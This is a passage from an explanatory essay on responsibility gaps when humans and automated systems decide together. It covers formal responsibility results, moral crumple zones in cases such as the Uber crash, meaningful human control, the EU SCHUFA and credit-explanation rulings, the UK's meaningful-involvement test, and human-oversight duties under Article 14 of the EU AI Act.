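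The proof applies only to decisions with exactly two outcomes. With three, an agent who can rule out any one outcome but cannot choose between the other two is responsible for whatever happens without being a dictator. The proof also assumes that everyone knows what the others have already done. If Bob draws the short straw from Alice's hand, he could have guaranteed the long one by pulling the other straw, but he didn't know which was which. For such cases, Naumov and Tao ask whether the agent knew how to get the other result. Under this test, a procedure with a suitably informed dictator on every path is still gap-free, but some gap-free procedures lack such a dictator on at least one path.

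The opposite worry is that too many people are responsible at once. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao show that avoiding this also requires an elected dictatorship or, with only two agents, a plain dictatorship. But avoiding it may not be desirable. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) repeats Halpern's example of a river whose fish die only if two factories both pollute it. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so it seems fair to hold both responsible.

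In the clinic, sending a patient home after a red light leaves a gap in responsibility. The doctor could not order treatment without a green light, and nobody else could guarantee treatment because the doctor could refuse to sign. The hospital can close this gap by letting the doctor overrule the light whether it is red or green. She is then responsible for every result under Naumov and Tao's definition, even on busy afternoons when she signs without looking.

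### The moral crumple zone

The doctor is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

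One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had signaled the valve to close. Many early accounts blamed operator error, although the operators were reasoning from what the panel showed them.

A later case is harder to judge. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found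 that she was looking at her phone. She was at fault, but she may also have taken blame that belonged partly to others.

Elish's cases show how the pattern works but not how common it is. Edmond Awad and colleagues found some experimental support for the pattern in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one of the two had made an error, participants mostly blamed that one, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. The participants were judging short written stories, and a jury that hears weeks of engineering evidence might judge differently.

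### Control without a hand on the controls

If the formal power to overrule a machine is not enough to make someone responsible, we need to know what is. One proposed answer is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines it by two conditions.

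They call the first "tracking". The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The clinic's afternoon shift failed this condition when the drug became more harmful and everyone kept treating patients as before. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it. The doctor knows that she is answerable but doesn't know where the cut-off came from. If the vendor's engineers understand the software but consider treatment someone else's responsibility, the clinic fails this condition too.

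On this account, the person in control does not need to be able to guarantee a result or be near the screen. A committee chair who understands the protocol, watches its results and changes it when the drug changes could satisfy both conditions. Having a veto is not enough by itself for a doctor to satisfy either one. The account is therefore a good guide to where an organisation should put its effort.

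It is less good at settling disputes about values. The patient who dreads a week of worry and the committee that wrote the protocol have different reasons, and the system cannot respond fully to both. Tracking can at least be tested by changing the facts and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. Tracing depends on what somebody understood, which an investigator has to piece together from training records, emails and interviews.

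### When a credit score is a decision

Judges and regulators have had to answer the narrower question of whether a person or a machine took a particular decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

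The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this rule to a shared choice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan and sends it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the details and weightings as a trade secret. It also maintained that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

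The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on that score. If the test is formal authority, SCHUFA was right that the lender made the decision, because the lender had the right to grant or refuse the loan. Decision theory also seems to support SCHUFA's position, because a probability alone is not a recommendation. But according to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the lender's response was in effect fixed once SCHUFA had calculated the score.

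The CJEU also argued that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could be left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not decided, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling put the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had that information. This is compatible with the bank having also made a decision, so one refused loan can result from two decisions.

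A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observed that a refusal of credit could more clearly be a decision than a score could, and that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. This makes the test empirical but awkward to apply. The same SCHUFA score could be a decision at one bank and only advice at another, and SCHUFA does not control how either bank uses it. Like override rates, a high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of reliance, because a careful bank that examined every applicant from scratch might refuse nearly all the same people.

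### The right to an explanation

A second case, C-203/22, concerned what the company must then explain. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) recounts that an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. She asked for the reasons, but according to the CJEU's judgment, the information she received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit.

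The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that handing over an algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

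The CJEU suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This causal explanation has a weakness when the result is overdetermined, meaning that more than one factor was enough to produce it. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with a recent default and anyone with an income below €20,000, and an applicant has both. Changing either one alone would make no difference, so a useful explanation has to mention the combination.

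### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Organisations may now take most significant decisions this way, although stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

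The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations declaring whether particular kinds of case qualify. For now the best guide is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, the test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO (2026) consulted on fuller draft guidance until the end of May. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that under the draft, occasional spot checks are not enough and reviewers need training in the system's logic and limits.

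The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The clinic's doctor, who could refuse to sign but never does, would pass that test but very probably fail the general one.

Many organisations seem to misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those that automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", as quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

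### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

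None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The missile launch has the same structure. Either person can prevent action on a false match, but neither can guarantee action on a true one, so by Naumov and Tao's definition nobody is responsible when the pair lets a real suspect go. The EU's legislators evidently chose to leave this gap in responsibility because they feared wrongful arrests more than missed suspects.

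### What an inspector could check

The four rules ask different things of the people involved, and some are much easier to verify than others.

| Rule | What it requires of a human | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | Nothing directly, but a score on which lenders draw strongly counts as a decision | How often a low score leads to refusal | Whether the lender would have refused anyway |
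| C-203/22 ruling | Somebody must explain the result afterwards | Whether the customer can understand the explanation | Whether it describes what the system actually did |
| UK Act of 2025 | Real influence before the decision takes effect | The reviewer's powers, training and timing | Whether the reviewer used any judgment |
| Article 14 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | The controls, instructions and warnings | Whether people notice errors in practice |

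All of them place the legal duty on an organisation, whether it supplies the score, takes the decision or builds the machine. A customer therefore has an organisation to contact even if nobody can establish which employee or program decided. This closes much of the accountability gap and gives the person at the screen some protection.

The harder column matters most when an organisation claims that its staff, not its software, made the decisions. Reviewers can have every formal power and still follow the machine. Training doesn't reliably prevent this, as Qazi's experiment with trained doctors showed. An inspector could test the claim by slipping wrong recommendations into a reviewer's queue, using invented or closed files so that nobody gets hurt. If a reviewer caught only 5 of 50, her true rate of catching such errors would very likely be below 25 per cent, and it would be hard to call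 her involvement meaningful. Neither the UK Act nor Article 14 expressly requires such a test.
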